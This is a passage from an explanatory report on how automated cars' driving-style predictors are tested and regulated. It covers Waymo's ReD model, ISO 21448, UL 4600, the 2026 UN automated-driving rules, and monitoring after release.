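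ReD would help testers judge how a car responds to a driver whose style it has misread. They could put ReD in the automated car's place when the other driver closes the gap, and fail the car if it crashes where ReD doesn't. Waymo says the model works when other drivers' intentions are unclear and needs no manual annotation, so it could run on thousands of scenes. But ReD only sets a standard for the automated car, so testers would still need another source of aggressive drivers. Waymo suggests the method could be extended to other kinds of road-user behaviour, which might eventually help testers simulate those drivers.

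### What the safety standards require

A style-aware predictor can cause a crash even when every part works as designed. The main standard for such hazards is ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), which complements ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults. ISO 21448 covers risks from inadequate specifications or performance, explicitly including the shortcomings of AI algorithms.

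Misrouting fits the standard's model of how harm arises. An aggressive driver who is driving smoothly is what the standard calls a triggering condition. It exposes a weakness in the router, which selects the cautious expert. The forecast then omits the possibility that the driver closes the gap, and the car begins an unsafe merge. The developer is expected to identify such weaknesses, reduce the risk, and test the system in both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The behaviour that IEEE 2846 treats as reasonably foreseeable is a sensible source of known scenarios.

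ISO 21448 also calls for acceptance criteria, which can be as simple as one accident per so many kilometres. To convert the 1-in-10,000 target to this form, suppose a car has 20 relevant encounters an hour, 2% of them with aggressive drivers. It would meet one such driver every 2.5 hours and have one failure every 25,000 hours, or every 750,000 km at an average of 30 km/h. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many failures end in a crash. The standard provides a general framework and leaves developers to set the acceptable rate. ISO currently lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

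UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. For a style-aware predictor, one claim in that argument might be that a wrong label never reduces the car's minimum distance. The forced-expert test and the design of the safeguard would both be part of the evidence.

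According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard lists topics a safety case must address, including the validation of machine learning, but sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different failure rates in predicting aggressive drivers.

### The UN rules in late 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The two texts, one for each of the international agreements on vehicle rules, were not yet in force worldwide by early December.

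Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each country in the agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of such a regulation into national law, but can decide that it is unable to. NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

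UN Regulation 185, part of a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, can't enter into force before late January 2027. In a legal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month, which can't be right for this regulation.

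In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that both texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, that it drives at least as well as a competent human, and that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. A developer who tested style estimates only on unrealistically polite simulated drivers would probably struggle to meet the last requirement.

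A proposal for the official guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. In October, Japan proposed considering whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own rules, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions. Such rules could affect cars whose networks have learned something like driving style but have no separate style component that anyone can test.

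Monitoring after release may be the most useful requirement for style estimates. A company could record each estimate and what the driver did next. In the invented example of 10,000 merges, the predictor gave drivers labelled cautious a 0.2% chance of closing the gap, but 1.1% did. After 1,000 merges ahead of such drivers, the company would expect two closed gaps and see about 11, enough to show the estimate is wrong.
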